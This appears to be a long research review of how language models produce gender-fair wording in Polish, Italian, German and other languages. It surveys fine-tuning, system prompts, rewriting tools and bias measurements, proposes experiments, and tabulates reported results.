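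Researchers could give the released Polish models everyday writing tasks, such as job advertisements, summaries, emails and stories, without mentioning gender or inclusion. Half the requests should contain a generic masculine and half should not, because the French models in Doyen and Todirascu's study used far more generic masculines when the question contained one.

Some test requests, such as a notice for a women's clinic or a biography of a named man, should also have only one correct gendered form. A model that always writes both the masculine and feminine forms would lose points on these. Other requests should ask only for spelling corrections to someone else's text, where users may not want the gendered forms changed.

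Each request would go to five systems built on the same base model:

| System | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | Gives the starting rate of generic masculines |
| Tuned model | Shows the effect of training on default behaviour |
| Model tuned to copy the IPIS source texts unchanged | Separates the effect of gender-fair examples from that of any extra training |
| Untuned model with a short gender-fair system prompt | Shows what a standing instruction achieves |
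| Untuned model, with the tuned model as rewriter | Shows what rewriting achieves |

Polish speakers who don't know which system wrote each answer would mark every mention of people whose gender is mixed or unknown. They would count any correct paired, neutral or symbol form as gender-fair. They would also mark wrong changes and rate text quality, since a model could avoid generic masculines by writing less about people.

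The tuned model should then answer the same requests again with an explicit instruction to use gender-fair language. This makes it possible to calculate how much of what the model can do on request it also does by default:

carry-over = (U − D) / (U − R)

U is the share of generic masculines in the untuned model's answers without the instruction. D and R are the tuned model's shares without and with the instruction. If U were 90 percent, D 80 percent and R 40 percent, carry-over would be (90 − 80)/(90 − 40), or 20 percent. A result near zero would mean that the training had taught the model to use gender-fair language only on request, and a result near 100 percent would justify calling the behaviour built in.

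The test wouldn't have to be large. With about 300 requests per system, researchers would have a four in five chance of detecting a drop from 80 to 70 percent in the share of answers that contain a generic masculine.

A second experiment could test the argument from Wei and colleagues. Researchers would train one model on proofreading, another on proofreading and summaries, and a third on proofreading, summaries and emails, using the same total number of examples for each. None of the models would see a job advertisement in training. If task variety makes gender-fair language carry over, each added task should reduce the generic masculines in the models' job advertisements.

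## Does it carry over to other languages?

Wróblewska and Żuk tested their tuned models only on Polish and on translation between Polish and English. Nobody knows yet whether a model tuned on IPIS also writes more gender-fair Czech or German.

Much of what a model learns from the Polish examples is how to build forms that are useless in other languages, such as "Pracownic\*y/e" (workers). German writers put the star before a feminine ending, as in "Lehrer\*innen", and don't change the verb. The experts who wrote the Italian examples for official documents ruled out stars.

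A model may also learn when a masculine form is generic, which could help in other languages. A German version of the Polish item about the piano jury would require the same decisions about which masculine forms to change and which to keep. Czech is probably the most promising language for transfer because its grammar is so similar to that of Polish. "Teacher" is *nauczyciel* or *nauczycielka* in Polish and *učitel* or *učitelka* in Czech, and past-tense verbs show gender in both languages.

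### One sentence in four languages

The translation benchmark mGeNTE shows how much the work differs between languages. Savoldi and colleagues took sentences from the European Parliament and had professional translators write neutral versions in each language. The last column of the table gives the average number of gendered words in sentences where the English doesn't show anyone's gender, such as one that begins "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law".

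| Language | Usual wording | One neutral wording | Gendered words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | *I pensionati* | *Le persone pensionate* (pensioned people) | 2.9 |
| Spanish | *Los pensionistas* | *Hay pensionistas que* (there are pensioners who) | 2.6 |
| Greek | *Οι συνταξιούχοι* | *Τα συνταξιοδοτημένα άτομα* (the retired individuals) | 2.3 |
| German | *Die Rentner* | *Die Menschen in Rente* (people in retirement) | 1.8 |

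The Spanish noun has the same form for women and men, so the translator only had to remove the masculine article *los*. The Italian translator had to replace the noun.

Even within one language, a sentence can usually be neutralised in more than one acceptable way. When three translators neutralised the same sentence, they all chose the same wording only 9 to 15 percent of the time, depending on the language.

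### Models recognise the need for neutral wording but often don't produce it

Each language in mGeNTE has 1,500 sentences. In half of them, the English shows a person's gender, as in "I trust the Commissioner will promise that he will exercise extra vigilance", and the translation should keep that gender. In the other half, the translation should be neutral.

Savoldi and colleagues gave these sentences to five open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to label the English sentence as "gendered" or "neutral" and then translate it accordingly. The two steps make it possible to measure how well a model identifies when a neutral translation is needed separately from how well it produces one.

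The models were good at labelling. Averaged over the four languages, their F1 scores ranged from 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 to 0.94 for Llama 3.3 70B, where 1 is perfect. The lowest score for a single language was 0.83, for Phi 4 in Greek.

The five models were much less reliable at translating. They handled the gendered sentences well but often used masculine or feminine forms where the translation should have been neutral. The paper shows these results in charts, without exact figures. In many cases, after labelling a sentence "neutral", a model translated it neutrally less than half the time. Only Qwen 2.5 72B in Spanish and German, and Phi 4 in German, followed their own "neutral" labels more consistently.

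Results were worst in Greek and Italian. The models' Greek was weaker in general, but their Italian was otherwise about as good as their Spanish and German. Savoldi and colleagues suggest that results may have been better in German because gender-fair writing is more common in that language. German also has the fewest gendered words to avoid, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Spanish has more of them than Greek and its results were still better.

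Researchers have tended to generalise from one language. In *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), the researchers tested GPT models only on Italian and expected the findings to apply broadly to other widely used languages with grammatical gender. But on mGeNTE, models that did fairly well in German or Spanish sometimes did badly in Italian.

Small gaps between languages mean little because the scores come from another model, GPT-4o. It agreed with human annotators on 96 percent of the Spanish translations they checked, but on 89 percent of the German and Greek ones. The scoring is also strict, since one gendered reference to a person makes the whole sentence count as gendered.

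### What the model pays attention to

To find out why labelling and translating come apart, Savoldi and colleagues measured which parts of the prompt influenced Qwen 2.5 72B most. The method gives every token in the prompt a score:

score of token *i* = |e*ᵢ* · ∂L/∂e*ᵢ*|

Here e*ᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and L is the sum of the model's raw scores for the words it produced. The derivative measures how much L would change if e*ᵢ* changed slightly, so a token with a high score had a large influence on the output. The researchers then counted how often the ten most influential tokens came from each part of the prompt.

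The definition of the task influenced the label far more than any other part of the input. The English sentence mattered little, except that words such as "he" and "her" often ranked high when it contained them. The model seems to use a shortcut, answering "gendered" if it finds such a word and "neutral" if it doesn't.

When translating, the model relied mainly on the written guidelines and the neutral sample translations. Its own "neutral" label had about the same influence whether the translation came out neutral or gendered, so the label had little effect on the wording.

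The shortcut makes the high labelling scores less encouraging for transfer to other languages. A model can label these English sentences by looking for "he" or "she", but to proofread Polish or German it has to decide whether a masculine noun refers to a man or to people in general, which the labelling test doesn't measure. The text may contain no pronoun that settles this, or only a masculine pronoun that is itself generic.

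The translation results suggest that models need guidance in the language they are writing. Neutral translation worked best with both the guidelines and an opening instruction that told the model to act as a specialist in gender-neutral language, and worst with neither. The larger models gained most from this help. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models.

### New pronouns in German

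German also has new pronouns for people who use neither *er* (he) nor *sie* (she). *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested two of them, *xier* and *en*, alongside *er* and *sie*. A typical item reads "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that ___ does not work at weekends). The program fills the blank with each of the four pronouns, and the version to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

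The tests covered seven models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The models almost always chose the matching pronoun for a masculine or feminine German noun, such as *der Tierarzt* or *die Tierärztin* ("the vet"). For a gender-neutral form such as *dier Tierarzt\*in*, either of two new pronouns counted as correct, but the models almost never chose one. They could use a new pronoun only if an earlier sentence had used it for the same person.

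Even then, accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added as many as five sentences about another person with a different pronoun. Averaged over all the tests with an introductory sentence, accuracy was 67 percent for *er*, 63 percent for *sie*, 67 percent for *xier* and 23 percent for *en*. In most of the errors, the models repeated the other person's pronoun.

Models trained only on German behaved much like multilingual ones. Training on more German text doesn't seem to help with forms that are rare in that text, so a developer who wants a model to use them would have to supply examples. The test is less informative about everyday gender-fair German, because it didn't offer a paired answer such as *er oder sie* (he or she). It also measured probabilities instead of generated text, and it included no reasoning models.

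*GRUFF* adapts an earlier English test to German. The task is nearly the same, but the English result did not carry over. Models did better with "he" than with "she" in English but showed no significant difference in German, probably because the German article and noun also show the person's gender.

### Does reducing bias in English help other languages?

Researchers have studied transfer between languages more closely for stereotypes and insults than for gender-fair wording. Early results were encouraging. *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 method called ADELE, which reduced bias across six languages.

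In *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024) trained four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters on English examples only and tested them in up to 19 other languages. They also checked how the training affected the models' general language skills.

The Panda training set has 95,000 English sentences, including some in which a person's gender has been changed, for example from "looked at him" to "looked at them". After training on it, the models preferred stereotyped sentences less often in nearly all the tests, both in English and in other languages. But they also became worse at answering questions and more likely to reply in the wrong language.

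Training against insults and threats in English also had a large effect in other languages. The researchers used preference training on 25,000 English prompts, with toxic continuations as the rejected answers. They had the models continue each toxic prompt in other languages 25 times, and recorded the toxicity of the worst continuation on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of these scores fell from 0.54 to 0.32 for Aya 23, from 0.47 to 0.28 for Aya Expanse and from 0.54 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 2 9B improved much less.

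Llama 3.1 also replied in the right language less often after this training. In one example, its answer to a German prompt was non-toxic but no longer in German. The two Aya models, deliberately trained on 23 languages, kept to the right language but wrote less fluently.

For the models other than Aya, toxicity fell more in languages that make up a larger share of text on the web (correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 in absolute value). Similarity to English in grammar or language family didn't predict the effect. If the same holds for gender-fair language, training on Polish might help Czech less, and German more, than we would expect from their grammar.

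Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend training in the language where the model will be used. Their advice probably applies even more strongly to gender-fair language. A model that learns to avoid an insult in English can also avoid it in German, because the meaning is the same, but it can't learn the feminine ending of a Polish verb by replacing "him" with "them" in English.

IPIS training can also have side effects. Training on its Polish translation items made Mistral-Nemo's translations into English much worse, possibly because the model replied in the wrong language. Anyone who tests a Polish-tuned model in German should therefore also check that it still writes good German.

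Researchers could measure transfer directly with the German sentence pairs that Amrhein and colleagues compiled. They would train one copy of a multilingual model on German pairs alone, and another on IPIS first and then on the same German pairs. Both copies would start with a few hundred German pairs and then get more. If the copy with Polish training needed fewer German pairs to reach the same score, the Polish training would have helped with German.

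### Does model size matter more than training in the language?

If every language needs its own examples, developers also have to choose whether to train a large multilingual model or a smaller one that specialises in their language. Results for Italian and Polish seem to support opposite choices.

The Italian evidence comes from CALAMITA, a collection of Italian tests by more than 80 contributors. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) reports results for four models, including their scores on the gender-fair challenge by Frenda and colleagues. Two of the four are different sizes of Llama 3.1, which is multilingual. The third, ANITA, is the smaller Llama with extra training on about 240,000 Italian instructions, many of them machine translations. The fourth is Minerva, which its developers trained from scratch on text that was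 half Italian and half English.

| Model | Parameters | Neutral rewriting, university texts | Neutral rewriting, parliament | Rewriting with schwa | Neutral translation | Translation with schwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ANITA | 8 billion | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
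| Minerva | 7 billion | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

(The schwa scores are coverage multiplied by accuracy, and the others are the share of sentences that a classifier judged correct.)

Nissim and colleagues conclude that a model's size contributes more to gender-neutral writing than training in Italian does. They base this on reading the models' answers in a separate rewriting task that also used the parliament sentences. The large Llama changed *i politici* (the politicians) to *le persone con ruoli politici* (people with political roles). ANITA and Minerva mostly kept the masculine. The small Llama often kept it too, and sometimes changed the meaning, for example from "the politicians do not decide" to "the citizens decide".

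The scores in the table only partly support this conclusion. The large Llama is best at all three kinds of rewriting. But ANITA scores more than twice as high as the small Llama at neutral rewriting and comes within four points of the large one on the parliament sentences. If the scores are taken at face value, Italian training closes most of the gap between the small and large models.

Neither reading is reliable, because the classifier checks whether a sentence is neutral but not whether it still has the right meaning. A model can therefore score well by writing something unrelated. The researchers judged the answers quite poor overall. In a manual check of the large Llama's neutral rewrites, only 40 percent were fully neutral, well below its automatic scores.

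The neutral translation scores are even less informative. Half of those sentences should stay gendered, so a model that never wrote neutrally would still score about 0.50. All four models score between 0.56 and 0.61. In a manual check of 50 of the large Llama's translations, 82 percent were gendered and 6 percent were inclusive. The small Llama's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is better at neutral translation.

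The large Llama model did better with the schwa than with ordinary neutral wording, perhaps because changing an ending is simpler than rephrasing a sentence. But in 29 percent of the rewrites the researchers checked, it also put the schwa in words that had nothing to do with people's gender, such as *lə opzionə* for "the option".

In Polish, by contrast, specialised models scored five to ten points higher after tuning than related multilingual models of the same size. Bielik, with 7 billion parameters, even scored slightly higher than the multilingual Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion.

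The two sets of results are compatible. The Italian models were prompted, with no gender-fair training. The untuned Polish models also scored close to zero, whether or not they were specialised. Proficiency in the language may help only once a model has gender-fair examples to learn from.

The comparisons also cover different size ranges. The larger Llama has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, while the largest model tuned on IPIS has less than twice as many as the smallest. Nobody has published results for a 70-billion-parameter model tuned on the Polish examples. Such a model might do better than any of the existing specialised models.

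A specialised model isn't essential. After Majczyk tuned it, Qwen3-8B, a newer multilingual model, matched the best Polish model. For a language without a good specialised model, a recent multilingual model and a few thousand human-written examples look like a sensible start.

### Newer models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models released in 2024 or earlier. The most recent leading model in these studies is GPT-5, from 2025.

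*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tests GPT-5 and other models on translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. Every model favoured masculine forms for occupations. GPT-5's choices were among the closest to the real shares of women and men in each job, but the correlation was only moderate (above 0.4). The test measures which gender a model chooses for an occupation, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 can write gender-fair Spanish on request.

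Newer models may be much better at gender-neutral translation. In the Italian rewriting test, GPT-4.1 did far better than any open model when given a short prompt and eight examples. The poor neutral translations on mGeNTE all came from open models, so they probably underestimate what the leading models can do with clear instructions. Running mGeNTE on current models would show whether they now produce good neutral translations, and whether Italian and Greek still lag behind.

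## Does gender-fair wording change what a model assumes about people?

Gender-fair wording changes a model's assumptions only a little in the few experiments that measure the effect. A model "assumes" that a doctor is a man if it gives masculine words a higher probability when the text doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. These associations are separate from the form of the text, so a model could write *lekarz lub lekarka* (a male or female doctor) in every job advertisement and still make the doctor a man in most of its stories.

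Rewriting after generation can't remove this tendency because it doesn't change the model's weights. Training does, so it might change the model's associations as well as its wording. Wróblewska and Żuk aimed only to change the wording, not to reduce the model's gender bias. The hope that training also changes the associations is based on other studies, mostly in English.

### Gendered people behind neutral words

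A model can still assume a person's gender when the prompt uses a neutral noun. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to describe a fictional person in German and gave no hint of the person's gender. The prompts used *die Person*, which is grammatically feminine, or *der Mensch* (the human being), which is grammatically masculine. Both nouns can refer to people of any gender.

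Every model favoured one gender. Claude 3 Haiku wrote about women 93 percent of the time, while Mistral Nemo wrote about men 72 percent of the time. The noun's grammatical gender also had an effect. It matched the person's gender in 80 percent of GPT-4o mini's texts, compared with about half expected by chance. The Polish noun *osoba* (person), which the Polish guidelines allow in official documents, is grammatically feminine and might have the same effect.

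Those models date from 2024. Newer ones mostly avoid stereotypes when a prompt names a person's group. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) instead implies the group through typical characteristics. When the text didn't contain enough information to answer a question, all eight open-weight models gave more stereotyped answers if the group was only implied than if it was named. The proprietary models also had trouble leaving such questions open, but their answers were less stereotyped. The test covers demographic groups in general, so the effect for gender alone may differ.

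### Fine-tuning on neutral English

In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) tested whether training on neutral wording makes a model less stereotyped. They searched 200 million tokens of English web text for nouns with gendered beginnings or endings, such as "man-" or "-girl". "Spokesman" appeared 44,004 times and "spokeswoman" 14,044 times. They then wrote a neutral variant for each noun, which gave them 692 pairs, such as "crewman" and "crew member" or "hitman" and "assassin".

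They then prepared two versions of a training text of about 514,000 tokens. In one, they replaced only the gendered nouns, so "He told newsmen" became "He told reporters". In the other, they also used the rewriter by Vanmassenhove and colleagues to replace the gendered pronouns, which gave "They told reporters".

The experiment used three small models and three measures of bias:

- CrowS-Pairs has 262 pairs of sentences about gender, such as one that says women can't drive and one that says men can. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, and 50 is ideal.
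- RedditBias compares how well the model predicts sentences that differ in one word, such as "mom" or "dad" in a sentence about cleaning. A negative score indicates a stereotype.
- HONEST gives the percentage of hurtful words among the model's completions of sentences about women and men.

The table shows the results after three passes through the training text.

| Model | Training text | CrowS-Pairs | RedditBias | HONEST |
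|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 56.87 | −1.28 | 14.0% |
| GPT-2 | Neutral nouns | 54.58 | −1.54 | 11.0% |
| GPT-2 | Neutral nouns and "they" | 54.20 | −1.54 | 12.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | None | 55.73 | −1.83 | 7.9% |
| Phi-1.5 | Neutral nouns | 51.91 | −2.72 | 8.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | Neutral nouns and "they" | 51.91 | −2.71 | 9.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | None | 60.15 | −0.50 | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | Neutral nouns | 52.87 | −1.61 | 1.2% |
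| RoBERTa-large | Neutral nouns and "they" | 49.04 | 0.22 | 2.8% |

All three models moved closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs. RoBERTa's 11-point improvement amounts to about 29 sentence pairs. GPT-2's improvement amounts to only seven pairs, which could be chance. But Phi-1.5, the newest of the three, became more stereotyped on RedditBias and slightly more hurtful on HONEST.

Bartl and Leavy also didn't train a control model on the same text with its original wording, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself. The most favourable results come from CrowS-Pairs, but Gnadt and colleagues cite an audit which estimated that at most 6 percent of its items are valid for measuring bias.

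Altered training text can also teach a model unintended associations. *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment* (2025) describes this risk for text in which researchers swapped "he" and "she". The model may learn to associate a gender with the harmless phrases around the pronoun, such as "give us a call this afternoon".

### Neutral training compared with a later correction

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from ordinary text, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of neutral wording. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy therefore trained small word embedding models from scratch. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts.

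The researchers trained one set of embeddings on about 250 million tokens of ordinary English and another on the same text after gender-neutral rewriting. They used the rule-based rewriter because the neural version often turned email addresses, digits and rare words into unintelligible text. For comparison, they applied a standard correction called hard debiasing to the ordinary embeddings. This method estimates which part of the embeddings represents gender and sets that part to zero for words that should be neutral.

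The Word Embedding Association Test measures whether a word is closer to men's or women's words:

association of a word = average similarity to men's words − average similarity to women's words

The test adds up these values for one set of words, such as words about maths, and subtracts the total for another set, such as words about art. A result of zero means no stereotype.

| Test | Ordinary text | Neutral text | Ordinary text, corrected afterwards |
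|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Maths and arts | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Science and arts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Men's and women's professions | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Computer science and childcare | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Gender recovered by clustering | 66% | 64% | 93% |
| Gender recovered by a trained classifier | 98% | 96% | 100% |

Neutral training lowered the five association scores by 5 to 22 percent, while the correction removed nearly all of the association. When the scores were standardised, neutral training clearly improved only those for computer science and childcare, and the scores on the two tests involving the arts got worse.

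The last two rows show how much gender information remains in the embeddings after the correction. A program used the corrected embeddings to sort words with a strong gender association into two groups, without being given the associations. Its groups matched the original associations 93 percent of the time. Words once linked to women were no longer closer to words for women than to words for men, but they were still close to each other.

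Bartl and Leavy conclude that neutral training has a more comprehensive effect than hard debiasing. But neutral training barely reduced the hidden information either, from 66 to 64 percent, so its advantage comes almost entirely from hard debiasing's bad result. The experiment is also only a rough parallel to rewriting after generation, because hard debiasing changes the model's numbers, while a rewriter changes only its text.

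### What models infer from gender-fair nouns

In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) adapted an experiment on French readers to test whether a gender-fair noun changes which people a model predicts will be mentioned next. One sentence introduces a group, as in "Die Tierärzt\*innen warteten auf den Stufen" (the vets were waiting on the steps). The next says that some of the men, women or people were in a good mood. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to *Männer* (men), *Frauen* (women) and *Personen* (people) in the second sentence.

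The test used one German model, LeoLM Mistral, with 7 billion parameters. Ten nouns appeared in eight forms: masculine, feminine, paired in both orders, and with a capital I, colon, gender star or underscore. Of the three words for people compared, *Männer* ("men") was the most probable after every form, even after the purely feminine *Tierärztinnen* ("female vets"). The choice among these three words accounted for 33 percent of the variation in the model's log probabilities, and the form of the noun for only 3 percent.

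All the gender-fair forms still made *Frauen* and *Personen* more probable than the masculine form did, and the gender star raised *Frauen* the most. The model may favour *Männer* overall partly because the word is common in such sentences, whatever comes before it, so comparing the same word after different nouns is more informative than the overall lead of *Männer*.

When the German model wrote its own continuations, it mostly kept to the gender in the prompt, and it used paired forms only after prompts that contained them. This evidence is limited because the model often just repeated the noun and one researcher annotated all 160 continuations.

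The English tests covered six models. In the largest, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, "men" was three times as probable as "women" after a neutral plural such as "athletes". After a neutral singular, "he" was nearly nine times as probable as "they". (The paper describes this as "88% higher", but its ratio of 0.12 means that "they" was 88 percent less probable than "he".)

One of the six was the GPT-2 model that Bartl and Leavy had fine-tuned on neutral text. It now strongly favoured "they" for one person, even after a gendered noun such as "sportswoman". In the plural, however, it gave "men" the highest probability after neutral nouns, whereas the other English models favoured "people". This masculine default may have remained because the rewriting replaced pronouns and compounds like "newsmen" but left the plain word "men" in the training text.

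This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn gender-fair wording without learning the assumptions that the wording is meant to encourage. *Gender-Inclusive Language in Bias Measurement and Mitigation for Large Language Models* (2025), a doctoral thesis on the same line of research, still calls neutral text in training data and prompts a promising approach. Most of the results show change in the intended direction, but the effects are small or inconsistent.

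Nobody has published a comparable test of the Polish models tuned on IPIS. Researchers could translate the two-sentence items into Polish and compare the models' probabilities before and after tuning.

### Switching off neurons

Developers can also intervene inside a model without training it. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) examines neurons, the small computing units in a model's layers, that respond to gendered wording. The researchers ran masculine, feminine and neutral English sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and selected neurons that reacted much more strongly to one kind than to the other two. On the larger of their two datasets, most of these neurons were in the first three layers.

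The team then asked the models to rewrite sentences in a particular form and switched off the neurons tied to the other forms. When the target was the feminine form, the share of feminine words in Qwen's output on the larger dataset rose by 0.17 percentage points, or about one extra feminine word in 590. Neutral rewriting benefited least. In four tests, the share of neutral words rose once, stayed the same once and fell twice.

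The effect appears larger in human ratings. Two annotators found the right gender in 99 and 94 percent of the outputs, up from 85 and 87 percent without the intervention. One of them also thought the outputs preserved the meaning less often, 86 percent of the time instead of 93.

All of these tests measure wording, not whether the model still associates nurses with women when a prompt leaves the gender open. You et al. suggest that the early layers capture cues such as pronouns and gendered job titles, so even an intervention inside the model may change only its wording.

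### Does neutral wording hide women?

Some researchers argue that neutral wording can make bias worse. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue an English story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The models wrote 23,800 stories across seven animals and four settings, and the researchers sorted them by the pronouns used for the animal. They counted a story as neutral if it used "it" or "they", or just repeated a name such as "the bear".

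The last column of the table gives the share of feminine characters among those with a gender.

| Writer | Neutral | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
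| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Finkley and colleagues argue that models that rely on neutrality to counter bias may erase women instead. The models' stories about a trip to the river were 65.6 percent neutral, 31.6 percent masculine and 2.8 percent feminine. The models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine characters and almost four fifths fewer feminine ones than the roughly 1,300 people surveyed, who continued only the river stories.

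Neutral wording seems to hide the models' preference for masculine characters more than it creates it, although six models are too few to be sure. OLMo3 used neutral wording most often, yet it had the second-highest share of feminine characters. GPT-5.1 used it least often, and about two thirds of its characters were masculine. If GPT-5.1 or Gemini used neutral wording less often but kept its current preferences, nearly all the newly gendered animals would be masculine.

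Finkley and colleagues attribute the neutral wording to developers' efforts to reduce bias, but acknowledge that this is speculation. "It" is also an ordinary English pronoun for an animal, and the models almost never used "they", so the stories are an imperfect guide to gender-fair writing about people.

Stories about people at work have the opposite imbalance. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models on 106 occupations, and the share of female characters typically ranged from 65 to more than 80 percent, depending on the model. Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they expected developers to have corrected stories about occupations but not those about animals. If they are right, developers have changed how models write about occupations without removing the underlying association.

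### Do paired forms avoid the problem?

A paired form names women every time. *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review of research on pronouns, explains that reformers in languages with gendered nouns have mostly chosen to make women visible, because the generic masculine had hidden them. In languages like English, reformers more often choose neutral wording.

Studies of readers mostly support paired forms. In the large German experiment by Brohmer and colleagues, the paired form brought more women to mind than a neutral request did. Roos and De Mulder (2025) asked 130 participants to name the first three people they thought of after reading a Dutch noun such as *zangers* (singers). Those who read a pair, such as *zangers/zangeressen*, named more people who weren't men. But FORRT's *Social Effects of the Generic Masculine* reports that in an earlier German experiment,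 neutral forms worked as well as forms that name women.

Paired forms also have drawbacks. They name only women and men, so they leave out people who are neither. According to the editorial *Language, Cognition, and Gender*, Horvath and colleagues found that paired forms made women more visible but lowered readers' salary estimates for professions dominated by women.

There is little evidence that paired forms work better than neutral ones in language models. In the German test by Bartl and colleagues, *Männer* (men) remained the most probable word after paired forms, and the gender star raised the probability of *Frauen* (women) more than the pairs did. The test included no neutral nouns such as *Lehrkräfte* (teaching staff), so it can't show whether naming women works better than leaving gender out.

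Mewes and colleagues provide some indirect support for explicit forms. They found only weak stereotyping in German models' choice of pronouns, which they attribute to the language's explicit gender marking. But their result concerns people whose gender is clear from the text, so it may not apply to paired forms, which refer to a mixed group or an unknown person.

A rewriter might still influence a model's assumptions within a single conversation. If the system puts the rewritten answer back into the chat history, the context for the model's next answer will contain gender-fair nouns instead of masculine ones. In the German test, such nouns made *Frauen* more probable in the next sentence. The effect would end with the conversation, because the rewriter doesn't change the model's weights.

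## Where is each route used, what does it cost, and who decides?

Organisations that want gender-fair text usually seem to put a standing instruction in the system prompt instead of using training or rewriting. The instruction is quick to write and needs no access to the model's weights. Rewriting is available to users as an optional feature of a translation service. Gender-fair instruction tuning has so far produced research models.

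### System prompts in organisations

Schmidt and Hess (2026), in *Tackling the Generic Masculine*, write that organisations typically rely on system prompts or on settings such as lists of preferred and blocked terms. They cite no survey of organisations, but they did test how well such a prompt works in German.

The GenScore-DE test covers 50 situations at work and in everyday life. Each has a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version, which makes 150 prompts. In English, the three versions might be about the daily tasks of "an actor", "an actress" and "a performer". Llama 3.3 70B labels each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed, where "mixed" covers paired forms and forms with a star or colon.

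The neutrality score is the share of answers that are neutral or include more than one gender. The prompt match is the share of answers that use the same gender as the prompt. Schmidt and Hess ran Mistral 7B with and without a system prompt that told it to avoid the generic masculine and prefer participles such as *Mitarbeitende* (employees).

| Score | No system prompt | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
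| Neutrality | 12% | 42% |
| Prompt match | 47% | 24% |

The system prompt raised the number of gender-fair answers from 18 to 63, but the other 87 still fell short.

Schmidt and Hess expected the prompt match to fall. A model that answered everything neutrally would match only the 50 neutral prompts, or 33 percent. The score doesn't distinguish between welcome changes, where the model replaces a generic masculine in the prompt, and mistakes, where the user asked about a particular woman and the answer hides her gender.

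The judge model gave the same label 99 percent of the time when it repeated the task, but it could be consistently wrong. Schmidt and Hess checked the results by hand for plausibility but give no accuracy figure. Mistral 7B is a small model, and a stronger one would probably follow the instruction more often, as GPT-4.1 did in the Italian rewriting test. The test is free to use, so an organisation can run the same 150 prompts on its own system to see how often it follows the instruction.

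### Rewriting in products and at work

The translation company Textshuttle, which later merged with Supertext, offered gender-fair rewriting in a test version of its service. One model translated the text and a second rewrote the translation, according to Todesco (2023) in *Research for genderfair translation at Supertext*. Users could choose gender-fair wording for translations into German or English. The German version used a colon, as in *Lehrer:innen*, and the company planned to add the gender star.

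Todesco cites the survey by Amrhein and colleagues in support of the feature and calls its volunteers "ordinary members of the public". But these volunteers already cared about gender-fair language, so their ratings don't show how many of the company's customers would want the option.

A manager, a developer and a content designer at Piazza Copernico, an Italian company that produces online courses, all wanted a tool that marks gendered passages and suggests alternatives, and none wanted automatic changes. They answered written questions separately, as Piergentili (2026) reports in *Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation*. The manager and the designer worried that unsuitable rewrites would go unnoticed. The developer wanted the tool to explain each suggestion so that writers would not have to trust it blindly. The answers come from only three people, at a company that already cared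 about the subject.

A tool like this first has to find the gendered sentences, and a small model can do that. Piergentili tested a classifier with 110 million parameters on 1,900 Italian sentences, and it labelled 85.6 percent of them correctly. Qwen3 32B, the best of the general models, is almost 300 times as large and labelled 81.3 percent correctly.

The classifier found 77 percent of the gendered sentences. It also wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the neutral sentences about people and 5 percent of the sentences that mentioned no people. Suppose a course has 100 sentences, of which 10 are gendered, 30 are neutral sentences about people and 60 mention no people. The classifier would flag about 14 sentences, 8 of them correctly. A writer can quickly dismiss the six false alarms, but would have to read the whole course to find the two gendered sentences that the classifier missed.

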